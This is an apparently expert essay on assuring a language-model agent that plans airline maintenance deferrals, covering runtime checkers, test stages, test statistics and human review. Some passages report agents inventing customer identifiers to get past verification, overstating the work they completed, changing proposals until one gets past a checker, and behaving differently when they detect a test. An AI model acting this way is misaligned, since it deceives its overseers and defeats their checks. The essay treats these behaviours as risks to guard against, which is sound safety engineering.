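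There is another difficulty, because classic Simplex needs a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe beforehand, and nobody has proved anything of the kind about a maintenance office. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery under software control.) Neither controller needs verification, and the decision module needs no knowledge of how either works inside. At each step:

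1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The baseline controller builds a complete backup plan that begins with that action.
3. The decision module uses a model of the system to predict what the whole plan would do.
4. If the system stays safe throughout, and can stay safe indefinitely after the plan ends, the module stores the plan and carries out its first action.
5. If not, or if the calculation takes too long, the module carries out the next action of the last plan it accepted.

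The system always has a safe plan to follow, because it starts with one stored and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan. This proof of safety holds however badly the two controllers perform, but it requires a correct decision module and an accurate model of the system. It does not show that the system is useful, because a module that rejected every new plan would still count as correct.

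Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that flew towards one another across a circle. With three aircraft and only neural networks for collision avoidance, two aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart with the same networks serving as its baseline controller. With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft, both approaches were safe, but Black-Box Simplex was less intrusive. The networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them stay nearer to their direct routes and pass at 1,600 feet. These results come from simulations, where an accurate model of an aircraft is available, and no airline has a comparable model of its operations over the next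 ten days.

### When a schedule is recoverable

A drone that has landed or a car that has pulled over is safe while it stays there, but a maintenance plan has no equivalent state, and power grids and ambulance services cannot stop at all. The airline can ground any single aircraft, but only if someone knows there is a reason to. Stopping the agent leaves the 80 deferrals in the maintenance system, and an error in one of them may have no effect until an evening flight three days later.

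Railway planners have a definition of recoverability that fits this situation better. Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues, in *The Concept of Recoverable Robustness, Linear Programming Recovery, and Railway Applications*, treat a plan x and a recovery method A as a pair. The pair is recovery robust if

A(x, s) ∈ Pₛ for every scenario s in S

where S is the list of likely scenarios and Pₛ contains the plans that are feasible in scenario s. Put simply, whichever likely disruption occurs, the named method can repair the plan. The method must also work within limits, such as a maximum delay to any train or a maximum cost. Without those limits almost any plan would count as recoverable, since the planners could start again from nothing.

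They developed the idea because the stricter alternative is unusable. A timetable that could survive every likely disruption unchanged would have to lengthen each train's journey by the total disturbance likely across the whole network.

For the airline, x is the maintenance plan that would result from the proposal, A is the controllers' procedure for planning by hand, and Pₛ contains the plans that break no repair limit. Suppose one base can make six repairs a night, or 18 in three nights, and 16 of its open defects reach their limits by the third night. The agent proposes to move two of tonight's repairs to later nights so that two aircraft can fly late. The base can then make 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 repairs, which is just enough, and every repair stays within its limit.

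Suppose the list of likely scenarios includes a technician being ill for one night, which reduces the number of repairs by two. Under the old plan the base could still make 18 − 2 = 16 repairs and meet every limit. After the agent's change it could make only 14, and two aircraft would have to stop flying or need an extension. The proposal is legal and feasible, but it is not recoverable. The checker can detect this with simple arithmetic for each night up to the latest repair limit. The airline has to set how far ahead the check looks, because an agent that could choose this itself might leave out the night on which the plan fails.

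Recoverability thus depends heavily on spare capacity, which an efficient-looking schedule may have used up. *Reliable Reserve-Crew Scheduling for Airlines* (2022) holds that an airline's ability to deal with absences and unavailable aircraft depends mainly on how flexible its crew schedule is, including its reserves. A crew-rostering agent should therefore be required to keep a minimum number of reserve crews unassigned, much as the maintenance agent should be required to keep a minimum number of repair slots free.

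This assurance is weaker than the Simplex theorem's. It covers only the scenarios on the list, and Liebchen and colleagues deliberately leave out catastrophes because a published timetable cannot reasonably be designed for them. It also assumes that the controllers can carry out the recovery in time. A blizzard that closes the hangars for three days is not on the list, so when one is forecast, the agent should automatically be restricted to giving advice.

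### How AgentSpec enforces rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for writing rules that software can enforce on an agent built around a language model. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. In this language, the airline's limit on bad-weather defects might look like this:

```
rule @bad_weather_defects
trigger
    defer_defect
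check
    affects_bad_weather_flying
    open_in_group_at_least(2)
enforce
    stop
end
```

The lines under "check" name small functions that a programmer writes once. The rule applies if all of them return true. AgentSpec connects to the software that runs the agent and can intervene before an action, after its result, and when the agent finishes its task. Besides stopping the agent, a rule can refer the action to a person for inspection, carry out a predefined action instead, or send the case back to the model for reconsideration. The airline should not rely on this reconsideration for anything safety-relevant, because the same model may repeat its error.

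Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three fields. For agents that write and run computer code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent refused or abandoned many of them and tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, but inspection showed that the agent had not written the risky code. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent, which is presumably the basis for the headline figure of over 90 percent. On inspection, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs, about one in six, to be harmless.

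One test gave a simulated household robot 250 hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79 percent of the tasks in a category, and with them it carried out none. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. In eight driving scenarios where a self-driving system had broken traffic laws, it complied fully once the rules were applied. Checking took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for the agent's whole task, so a checker is fast enough to run on maintenance proposals.

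The results are good evidence that simple rules can reliably block hazards already described, but weak evidence about unforeseen hazards, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that they then tested. Their experiment with rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, provides better evidence about unforeseen hazards. Those rules caught 87 percent of risky programs that the model had not seen, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples, while others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring and so kept the robot from watering a plant.

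### The case for checking in layers

AgentSpec checks an action just before the agent takes it. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check of this kind can be enough, however well designed, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They propose three layers and illustrate them with a care-home robot. Before the robot moves, the first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. Once the robot has observed its surroundings, the second checks whether it may operate in those conditions, so that it stays out of a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits the robot's speed and force while it moves.

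Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the layer assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees, with some probability, if the assumption holds. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. (*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) had already joined such contracts to Simplex for systems with many components.) If the user-facing layer works with probability p₁, the operational layer with p₂ and the functional layer with p₃, then whatever the connections between their failures,

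P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers has a 99.9 percent probability of working, the probability that all three work is at least 99.7 percent. For 73,000 proposals a year, that still allows up to 219 failures. Multiplying the first layer's probability by each later layer's success rate when the earlier ones have worked gives a more exact figure, but an operator would need to measure those rates.

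The argument is persuasive about timing. If the airline defers the landing light repair on 26 January and a planner gives that aircraft an evening flight on the 27th, nothing the checker could have read on the 26th would have revealed the problem. The airline should therefore run its rules again whenever the flight programme changes, and once more before each departure. It is less clear that the airline needs three separate layers, since one program run at all three times could do the same work. Bensalem and colleagues would reply that such a program merely hides the layers inside it.

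Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well for agents, because standard statistical methods assume that steps are independent, and each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones. A new model version also requires new estimates. Layers that share a language model can fail together, which is a good reason to write the airline's checker as ordinary software.

### What an envelope checker misses

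A checker can apply only the rules it has been given. Blocking everything outside a list of permitted actions stops actions nobody thought of, but it does not help when a permitted action is missing a condition, for example because no engineer considered how two defects might interact. Having a language model draft the rules from manuals would be quick but risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of such translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A wrong rule can be worse than a missing one, because people will assume the hazard is under control.

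The agent and the checker can also both receive the same wrong data. If a mechanic records a new lamp against the wrong aircraft, both programs read that the light on that aircraft works, and the proposal passes every rule. For the few facts that matter most, the airline can compare two sources, such as the mechanic's entry and the storeroom's record of which aircraft the part was for. If the sources differ, the handover rule applies.

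The landing light is a subtler case of this problem, because the checker looks up whichever MEL entry the proposal names. If the model has picked the neighbouring category D entry, the checker correctly calculates the limit for the wrong item and lets the proposal through. The controller has to catch this error until the airline replaces the pilot's free text with a choice from a list of components.

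A permitted action can also contain harmful text. The model could get a deferral's function, date and category right, but tell the crew in the note that the remaining landing light had passed an inspection that never happened. The checker can prevent this by filling the note with standard wording from the MEL and accepting an inspection result only if it comes with the number of a real inspection record.

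*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports invented values of this sort in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. Agents made up customer identifiers to get past a step that required them to verify who the customer was. This was the main way they completed tasks while breaking the rules. The paper proposes that software reject any identifier that does not come from a record.

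The paper's more important finding is that blocking non-compliant actions rarely led agents to complete their tasks correctly. A second stage, which checked each action against the company's policy, intercepted up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks correctly and within the rules. Elsewhere in the paper, the 94 percent refers to conversations with at least one interception, which is a weaker result. After a block, agents completed their tasks at most 21 percent of the time, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. Running an agent with the extra check also took at least twice as much text processing as running one without it.

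Those figures probably exaggerate the problem for the example airline, because both models were small and each checked its own actions. To keep the conversation going, the software also accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections, which no safety-relevant checker should do. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on this single study and needs replication. But the underlying problem applies to any checker, since blocking a proposal does not fix the defect that produced it. If the software returns the reason for each block, the agent may also keep changing its proposal until one gets through, so the airline's handover rule allows only two blocked attempts.

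If the checker passes 5 percent of the day's 200 proposals to controllers and each takes 15 minutes to plan by hand, the handovers add two and a half hours of work. In a snowstorm, with stale data and many open defects, the share might reach 30 percent, adding 60 cases and 15 hours of work when controllers are busiest. The airline should decide before winter which repairs come first in that situation and how many aircraft it is prepared to park, because on the day the quickest way to clear the queue will be to relax the rules.

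## Testing the agent before it is used

The envelope checker will stop some bad proposals, but the airline still needs to know how many the agent makes and how many get past the checker. It can find out in four stages, starting with old records and ending with a few real aircraft. The cheaper stages come first because they catch the common errors, and the later ones expose problems that don't appear in the old records.

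### Four stages and how to pass them

| Stage | What it can reveal | Before it starts | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Wrong categories, dates and restrictions | A frozen configuration, data restored to the time of each decision, answers checked by engineers | No inadmissible proposal in a fixed set of dangerous cases, and a review of every other failure |
| Simulation with injected faults | Responses to stale data, broken tools and misleading text | A passed replay, and a simulator that reproduces a normal month | The agent, checker or fallback contains every fault on the list |
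| Shadow operation | Cases and data problems that nobody thought of | A passed simulation, and proposals hidden from controllers | Three months including bad weather, with a review of every disagreement and no unresolved inadmissible proposal |
| Limited live use | How controllers, mechanics and the agent affect one another | A passed shadow stage, trained controllers and a rehearsed fallback | Eight weeks in which no inadmissible proposal reaches an aircraft and controllers keep up with the work |

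The durations are judgements, not standards. The airline should set its own criteria before testing begins, because a team that has spent months on an agent will find reasons to accept a result that falls just short of them. If the agent fails a stage and engineers change its instructions, the agent goes back to replay.

In a replay, the agent must see only what the controller could have seen. For the landing light that failed on 26 January, engineers have to remove the mechanic's later note naming the broken part, which would make the case too easy. They also need to check the test itself. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026), a benchmark of agents that train AI models for customers, admits a scenario only if a known-good configuration passes it and a documented mistake fails it. The airline could use the same method by scoring one correct deferral and one with the night ban deleted; if both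 pass, the scoring software is broken.

Simulation lets engineers create conditions too rare or too dangerous to wait for. They can freeze the flight programme at midnight, switch a tool to UTC, make two records conflict, or plant an old email containing an instruction to treat everything as category D. The faults to test come from the hazard analysis. Engineers should run each fault with the checker off and then on, so they know which part of the system contained it.

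*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a comparison for simulated robots directed by language models. Without enforcement, all eight injected faults got past the planning stage and six made a robot move. With a deterministic checker in place, the software blocked all eight before the forbidden action. Eight chosen faults are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the comparison shows that the checker was what stopped them.

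Shadow operation tests the agent on real defects, typing errors and delays rather than ones engineers have imagined. Controllers must not see the agent's proposals before they decide, or the airline will partly be measuring the agent's influence on them. Three months at 200 proposals a day gives about 18,000 cases. If it doesn't snow in those months, the airline can extend the stage into winter or exclude snowy days from the operating envelope.

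The agent's output does not affect the fleet during this stage, so the test misses one of the most important risks, which is that the agent's own proposals would change the conditions it has to work in. If the agent would leave defects open for 8 days where controllers leave them for 4, the fleet has 80 open defects during the test, and the agent is not tested with the 160 that its own proposals would produce. Engineers can estimate the effect by feeding the shadow proposals back into the simulator.

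Limited live use might cover four of the airline's 40 aircraft, with one controller approving every proposal and a second independently checking the MEL. At 20 proposals a day, eight weeks would yield 1,120 cases. That is too few to learn much about rare errors, but enough to see whether controllers stop reading the notes, whether mechanics understand the standard wording, and whether anyone can still plan by hand on a busy night. The stage should end if even one inadmissible proposal reaches an aircraft.

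### Why agreement with past decisions is a weak measure

The easiest way to score a replay is to count how often the agent makes the same decision as the controller. Suppose six of the day's 200 proposals need a restriction on flying at night or in bad weather. An agent that left out all six restrictions could still agree with the controllers in 194 cases, or 97 percent.

Disagreement with a past decision is an equally poor sign of danger. Repairing a lamp tonight and deferring the repair until Thursday may both be admissible. Some past decisions were also wrong, and an agent that matched them all would repeat the errors. Sometimes the controller acted on a phone call that left no record, so her choice looks odd to anyone who reads only the file. A safe flight doesn't show that a deferral was right, since most wrong deferrals never lead to an accident.

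It is better to have experienced controllers judge each proposal against written criteria, without telling them whether a colleague or the agent made it. There is some evidence that experts can do this consistently. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), assessors scored trainee controllers and two automated agents in a simulator. The assessors agreed strongly with one another, and were about as consistent when scoring the agents as when scoring the trainees. But neither agent used a language model, and a written maintenance proposal may be harder to judge than aircraft on a screen.

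Using a second language model to do the scoring is cheaper than using human experts, but less reliable. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement in ratings of the realism, difficulty and correctness of 30 industrial test scenarios, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Human experts reached 0.74 to 0.82. A language model given the same rubrics reached 0.61 and tended to underrate difficulty. Ordinary software should therefore check dates, categories and restrictions, and people should judge the rest.

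### Judging the action separately from the diagnosis

*ADMITBench*, published in August 2026 by the company Refiant and Imperial College London, turns this idea into an evaluation procedure for process plants. Unlike an ordinary test score, it separates whether the model correctly identified what is wrong from whether the action it proposed is admissible.

A model might correctly recognise that a chemical reactor is losing its cooling and then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading. The framework's term for this is a hidden action failure. Conversely, a model that cannot identify the fault may still be right to tell the operator to hold, verify or escalate, but a test of diagnosis alone would mark it wrong.

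The framework therefore scores an action record rather than a paragraph of advice. Each record contains the proposed action and its parameters, the asserted diagnosis, the evidence with its sources, and the checks already made. It also includes the model's authority and confidence, how to reverse the action, and the information an auditor would need. Software compares the record with a versioned plant profile, which describes the plant, its hazards and procedures, and the test cases.

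The comparison has seven tiers. An airline would have to write its own profile, but for the landing light the tiers might work like this:

| Tier | What the evaluator checks | Question for the landing light |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Record integrity | Do the aircraft and the MEL entry exist, and are all fields complete? |
| T1 | Evidence and state | Is the flight programme current? |
| T2 | Hazard understanding | Does the record recognise the danger of landing in the dark? |
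| T3 | Admissibility | Are the category, date and night ban right, and may the agent propose this? |
| T4 | Physical consequences | Would any flight before the repair need the missing light? |
| T5 | Utility | Is it better to repair the light tonight or on Thursday? |
| T6 | Audit | Can a reviewer reconstruct the verdict? |

T0 to T4 are hard gates. Failing any one of them makes the record ineligible, and no other result can make up for it. T5 ranks only the records that have passed all five gates, and T6 preserves the audit trail without changing the verdict. For a record e that passes the gates, the overall score is

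A(e) = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

where each s is a subscore between 0 and 1 for tiers T1 to T5, itself a weighted average of individual checks. A record that fails a gate gets no score at all. With a plain weighted average, a proposal that scored zero on admissibility and was perfect otherwise would get 0.80, which looks like a good mark for something the agent had no right to propose.

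The evaluator reports the first gate that failed and every other failed check, because one record can have several defects. The evaluator also fixes the length of T4's look-ahead period, so the model cannot shorten it. T2 requires only enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action, so a complete diagnosis is unnecessary if the right response is to hand the case to someone else. In one test case in the distillation-column profile, for example, the model lacks the authority to act and must escalate.

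Hard gates treat minor and dangerous failures alike. A missing identifier and a missing night ban both make a record ineligible, although only the missing ban could put an aircraft in danger, so the airline has to read the individual failures as well as count them. An agent could also avoid failures by escalating far too often. It is therefore useful to measure the safe success rate as well, which Dantas and colleagues' review defines as the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. If the agent handled 158 of 200 defects correctly, handed back 40 that it should have handled and made two inadmissible proposals, its safe success rate would be 79 percent.

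Release 0.1.0 of *ADMITBench* reports no model scores, so it does not establish how well any model performs or whether any model is safe. It contains two plant profiles, for a stirred reactor and a distillation column, and the same project wrote both. It has no held-out cases to test how an agent copes with unfamiliar ones. The release also does not establish that the method works in other industries, that operators would use the advice well, or that a plant may deploy an agent that passes. Its developers state these limits. They propose a harder test on Tennessee Eastman, a simulated chemical plant with several interacting units, but have published no results from it.

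A verdict is also only as good as the profile, which can omit the same hazards as an envelope checker's rules. Because the result is perfectly repeatable, it may look more authoritative than it is.

### What industrial agents have scored

Agents have been scored on related work. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 141 tasks on chillers and air-handling units, with sensor data and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. In one task, the agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use. The right answer is that no forecast is possible, because the chiller was switched off and its readings were all zero.

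OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best of the seven models, completing 65 percent of the tasks when a supervising agent could call specialist agents one step at a time. When the models had to write a whole plan before acting, GPT-4.1 fell to 38 percent and no model exceeded 46. The smaller models failed most of the work orders, the tasks closest to the airline's. One completed 2 of 36 and another completed 7. When the specialist agents could ask for clarification, Llama 4 Maverick rose from 59 to 66 percent, just above GPT-4.1. Llama 4 Maverick also marked the answers, so its one-point lead means little.

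Results varied widely with the equipment. Agents did almost perfectly on a set of tasks from a system already in production, but completed only 26.7 percent of 15 tasks on compressors in metro trains. A search of 881 task logs found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. A controller who reads only the agent's summary would struggle to notice such overstatements.

Li and colleagues' PHMForge, from April 2026, is a newer and stricter test. It has 99 tasks on eight classes of equipment, including aircraft engines, bearings and batteries. Agents use 39 software tools to estimate remaining life, classify faults, compare costs and apply safety rules. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the agent software Claude Code, solved 80.8 percent of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6 percent. Most failures came from making correct tool calls in the wrong order. Without the specialised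 tools, the Opus agent's score dropped to 25 percent, so testers would have learned little about the finished agent by testing the model alone.

Agents completed 84.1 percent of tasks of a familiar kind, but only 42.7 percent when they moved from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors. If an airline adds a second aircraft type, its existing replay results may not apply to that type.

Li and colleagues compare these scores with a threshold of about 85 percent, which they say industrial studies typically require before unsupervised use. For the example airline, a score of 85 percent would mean 10,950 wrong proposals a year, an error rate that might be acceptable for drafting reports.

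Both sets of scores are somewhat old. AssetOpsBench has grown to 467 tasks, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), and newer models have overtaken those that Patel and Li tested. *Argo-Bench* (2026), an October test of agents on company data, compares Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra. The best agents available now would probably do better on the maintenance tasks too, but a test on company data can't show by how much.

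A growing number of evaluations test agents on grid work. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) have agents search a model grid for pairs of failures that would overload a line, and the framework also covers proposing admissible remedies. A hidden evaluator recalculates the physics, so a well-written report alone earns no credit. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) cites several other test sets, including one for power dispatch. These tests use model grids, and their conditions are far from those in a control room handling 40 outage requests as a storm approaches.

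There are fewer relevant tests for rail and airlines, and as of October 2026 there does not seem to be any public evaluation of a general-purpose agent in train dispatch or airline disruption recovery. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) tests train rescheduling in a simulator, but its software learned that one task by trial and error and is not a general-purpose agent. For aviation, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model specially trained to produce landing sequences, which its developers scored by total delay and conflicts between aircraft. The test closest to the example airline's problem may be *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), in which agents work through emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Its developers found that agents omitted steps on some repeated runs and followed general knowledge where a particular aircraft's handbook required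 something else. A maintenance agent could make the same mistake by recalling another operator's MEL.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the airline runs n test cases and sees no inadmissible proposal. If each case independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of that clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound for large n is

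p ≈ 3/n

The example airline handles 73,000 proposals a year, which gives these results:

| Clean independent cases | Upper bound on failure rate | Inadmissible proposals a year at that rate | Time to collect at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 730 | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 73 | 15 days |
| 18,000 | 0.017 percent | 12 | 90 days |
| 219,000 | 0.0014 percent | 1 | 3 years |

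After 3,000 cases without a failure, the true number of failures might be zero, but the test cannot rule out 73 a year. To show that there is fewer than one failure a year, the airline would need about 219,000 cases without a failure. That is three years of its entire workload, and the supplier would probably retire the model before the test was finished.

One failure in 3,000 cases raises the bound to about 4.74/n, or from 73 to 115 failures a year. If engineers fix the cause and rerun the same cases without a failure, they still cannot claim 73, because they have adjusted the agent to fit those cases and need new ones to support a new claim.

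A fair objection to the bound is that it uses only the count. Engineers may have other reasons for confidence, such as a checker that makes some errors impossible, and a formal analysis could take those reasons into account. The objection is strong when ordinary software calculates a date, but much weaker when a language model interprets a pilot's rough prose, because the test results are then most of the available evidence.

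#### Cases that resemble one another

Real cases are not independent. The airline learns much less about the agent from ten reports of a dead landing light than from reports of ten different faults, because an agent that reads the first landing-light report correctly will probably read the rest correctly too. Cases are also related when they come from the same week and share its weather, or from the same aircraft and share its repair history.

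Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If the cases come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1, the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 3,000 cases consist of 300 kinds of defect with ten reports of each, and ρ is 0.5, the airline has the equivalent of 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545 independent cases, and the bound rises from 73 inadmissible proposals a year to about 400. *Argo-Bench* has the same problem because many of its tasks are variants of one another, so it calculates uncertainty by resampling its 146 underlying scenarios. An airline should likewise report how many distinct situations it tested, since software can easily generate many rewordings of the same defect report.

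#### Repeated runs of one case

The agent may answer the same case differently from run to run. If it gets a case wrong one time in ten, a single run will miss the error 90 percent of the time, and three runs will miss it 73 percent of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error.

Test reports can treat such variation in opposite ways, counting a task as solved if any run succeeds or only if every run does. If an agent succeeds on 80 percent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 99.2 percent, but the chance that all three succeed is 51.2 percent. The airline needs the second figure because a controller sees one proposal and cannot pick the best of three. Li and colleagues also report the share of tasks that an agent solves on all three runs. They found that results can vary even with the model's randomness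 set to zero, because the supplier's service does not always behave identically.

Running the same test case repeatedly gives better evidence about how the agent handles that case, but almost none about how it handles others. Thirty runs of 100 cases still cover only 100 cases, so it makes sense to save repeated runs for situations where one wrong answer could contribute to an accident.

#### Choosing hard cases on purpose

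A random sample of 3,000 proposals would contain only about 90 that need a night or weather restriction. If the airline instead tests the agent on 3,000 such cases and it gets them all right, the bound for that group is 0.1 percent of 2,190 a year, or about two errors a year. That is far stronger evidence about the dangerous part of the work than a random sample of the same size could give.

The airline cannot apply this result to the remaining 70,810 proposals, though, and any overall average must be weighted by how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose the agent fails on 5 percent of the hard cases and 0.1 percent of the rest. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of about 2.6 percent, which would imply roughly 1,860 failures a year. With the correct weights, the rate is about 0.25 percent, or 180 failures a year.

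The opposite error is more dangerous. Engineers choose cases that look hard to people, but an agent may fail on one that looks trivial. Nobody at TUI would have put the title "Miss" in a set of difficult cases. Comparing two versions on cases that the old one got wrong is also misleading. Some of those errors were chance, so the new version will tend to look better. A sensible test includes a random sample and a deliberately difficult one, with separate results for each.

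### Whether the test resembles the work

All these calculations assume that test cases resemble future cases. A simulator built from the airline's written procedures leaves out the informal ones. For example, a night mechanic might borrow a lamp from a parked aircraft and not record it until morning, leaving the stock record wrong for six hours. Unrecorded vehicle swaps gave London's ambulance software wrong data in the same way. Engineers can find some of these habits by sitting in the maintenance office for a few nights, and others by comparing the simulator's predictions with shadow operation.

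The wording of a task matters as well. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes varying a task without changing its meaning, by rephrasing it, renaming equipment, restating a period of time or adding irrelevant details. An agent that handles "left landing light inop" should also handle "LH ldg lt u/s", even with an unrelated remark about the coffee machine added. Patel and colleagues have not yet run the full study that would show how well such tests predict performance in service, but the changes take little effort to make.

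Another problem with public benchmarks is that a model may have seen the tasks and answers during training, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Dantas and colleagues list this contamination as one of the risks to all of their evidence. The airline's private records are less likely to have been in the training data, but its engineers can spoil them as a test by adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes.

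*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition built on the AssetOpsBench tasks. Teams improved their agents on 11 visible tasks, and the organisers then tested the agents on 11 hidden tasks about unfamiliar equipment. In planning, the average score fell from 54.0 percent on the visible tasks to 42.7 percent on the hidden ones. In execution, visible scores did not predict hidden scores (the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams). The team that led on the visible tasks fell from 72.7 to 45.5 percent, while two other teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6 percent.

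Those execution scores correspond to 8, 5 and 7 tasks out of 11, so chance results on a few tasks could explain much of the reversal. The unfamiliar equipment may also partly explain the fall in planning scores. The result is still a good reason not to choose a supplier by its rank on a short public test.

The airline should therefore keep some cases sealed until the final replay, and use them once. It can still give a supplier feedback without revealing those cases. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an online version of the competition platform, gives participants scores and groups of failures, such as repeated steps, but not the full record of each run.

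The least familiar threat to validity is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Since 2025, AI developers and outside evaluators have reported that some advanced models' written reasoning describes a situation as artificial, and that their behaviour sometimes changes when this happens. Most of this evidence comes from scenarios designed to elicit misconduct, and it is unknown how far it applies to routine maintenance planning. If detecting a test changes a model's behaviour, the test does not measure how the model ordinarily behaves. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

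The airline can at least remove the obvious clues, such as an aircraft called TEST-01 or a fleet in which every defect is a trick case. It can also compare results on similar cases in simulation and shadow operation. If the agent omits one restriction in 1,000 in the simulator and one in 200 on live data, something is wrong with the simulator, whether or not the model detected it. The agent could also detect shadow operation, because the next day's records will show that none of its deferrals took effect. Engineers can keep those records out of its memory, but this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

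### What testing can support on its own

Testing is most decisive when the agent fails. A few inadmissible proposals in dangerous cases are enough to reject a version without elaborate statistics, whatever its average score.

A test that finds no errors can be enough to justify using the agent where errors would do little harm. If the agent only moves a lamp replacement into a free hangar slot, 73 mistakes a year would waste 73 slots, which the airline may reasonably accept. Testing can also provide most of the assurance for a narrow component with known right answers, such as software that matches pilots' notes to entries in the minimum equipment list (MEL), provided the notes used in the test cover the fleet and its unusual faults.

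Testing cannot by itself justify letting the agent record deferrals on its own. Even after 3,000 independent test cases without an inadmissible proposal, the airline still has to allow for 73 such proposals a year. To keep the number that reach an aircraft below one a year, later safeguards must stop more than 98.6 percent of them. If the tests already included the envelope checker, the controller is the only safeguard left in the maintenance office.

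## Making human review an effective safeguard

The controller has to stop nearly all the inadmissible proposals that get past the envelope checker, and her signature is poor evidence that she does. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is inadmissible. A controller who approved all 200 proposals a day without reading them would be right 99.9 percent of the time and would let a bad one through about every five days. A year of signatures and safe flights could look much the same whether or not she had read the proposals.

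### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, the controller usually needs information that the agent did not select for her. For the dead landing light, she has to open the MEL and the live flight programme herself, or phone the mechanic. CISA similarly suggests training staff at industrial plants to check AI output against voltage readings, other sensors or their own senses. The action record in *ADMITBench* lists the sources behind a proposal, which gives her somewhere to start, but it does not include documents the agent never fetched.

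Asking the agent to explain its decisions is a weaker remedy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, giving users the reasons for an algorithm's decision does not consistently reduce over-reliance and occasionally makes them trust a wrong recommendation more.

She also needs the time to look and the competence to understand what she finds. The TUI commander had the flight plan as a second source and noticed that the figures disagreed, but he thought of an innocent explanation. The airline can guard against this by deciding beforehand which discrepancies stop a proposal, however plausible the explanation.

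Finally, the controller must be able to reject a proposal without a manager's consent, without proving the agent wrong and without being penalised. She is unlikely to be reprimanded, but if approving takes one click and rejecting means 15 minutes of planning by hand, each rejection gives her more work. If the airline also ranks controllers by the delays they cause, a rejection that leads to a delay counts against her. The airline should pass rejected proposals to a colleague to replan and leave delays out of her appraisal.

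### How dispatchers and captains share a decision

US law already makes the captain and the aircraft dispatcher jointly responsible for a domestic flight's preflight planning, delay and dispatch release, the document that authorises the flight (14 CFR 121.533, in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*). The dispatcher follows the flight's progress from the ground and must cancel or replan it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot operate safely.

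eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* requires the pilot in command and the dispatcher to sign the release, and allows them to do so only if both believe that the flight can be made safely. Either of them can therefore stop the flight by refusing to sign. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch.

The law also requires a dispatcher to be "thoroughly familiar" with the reported and forecast weather on the route before releasing a flight, and to give the captain all available weather reports and forecasts that may affect safety (eCFR, *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*). The captain must by law check the status of every defect logged on the previous flight. On the freedom to refuse, the FAA cites a recommendation by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, that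 airlines refrain from suggesting that a flight continue for the sake of the schedule.

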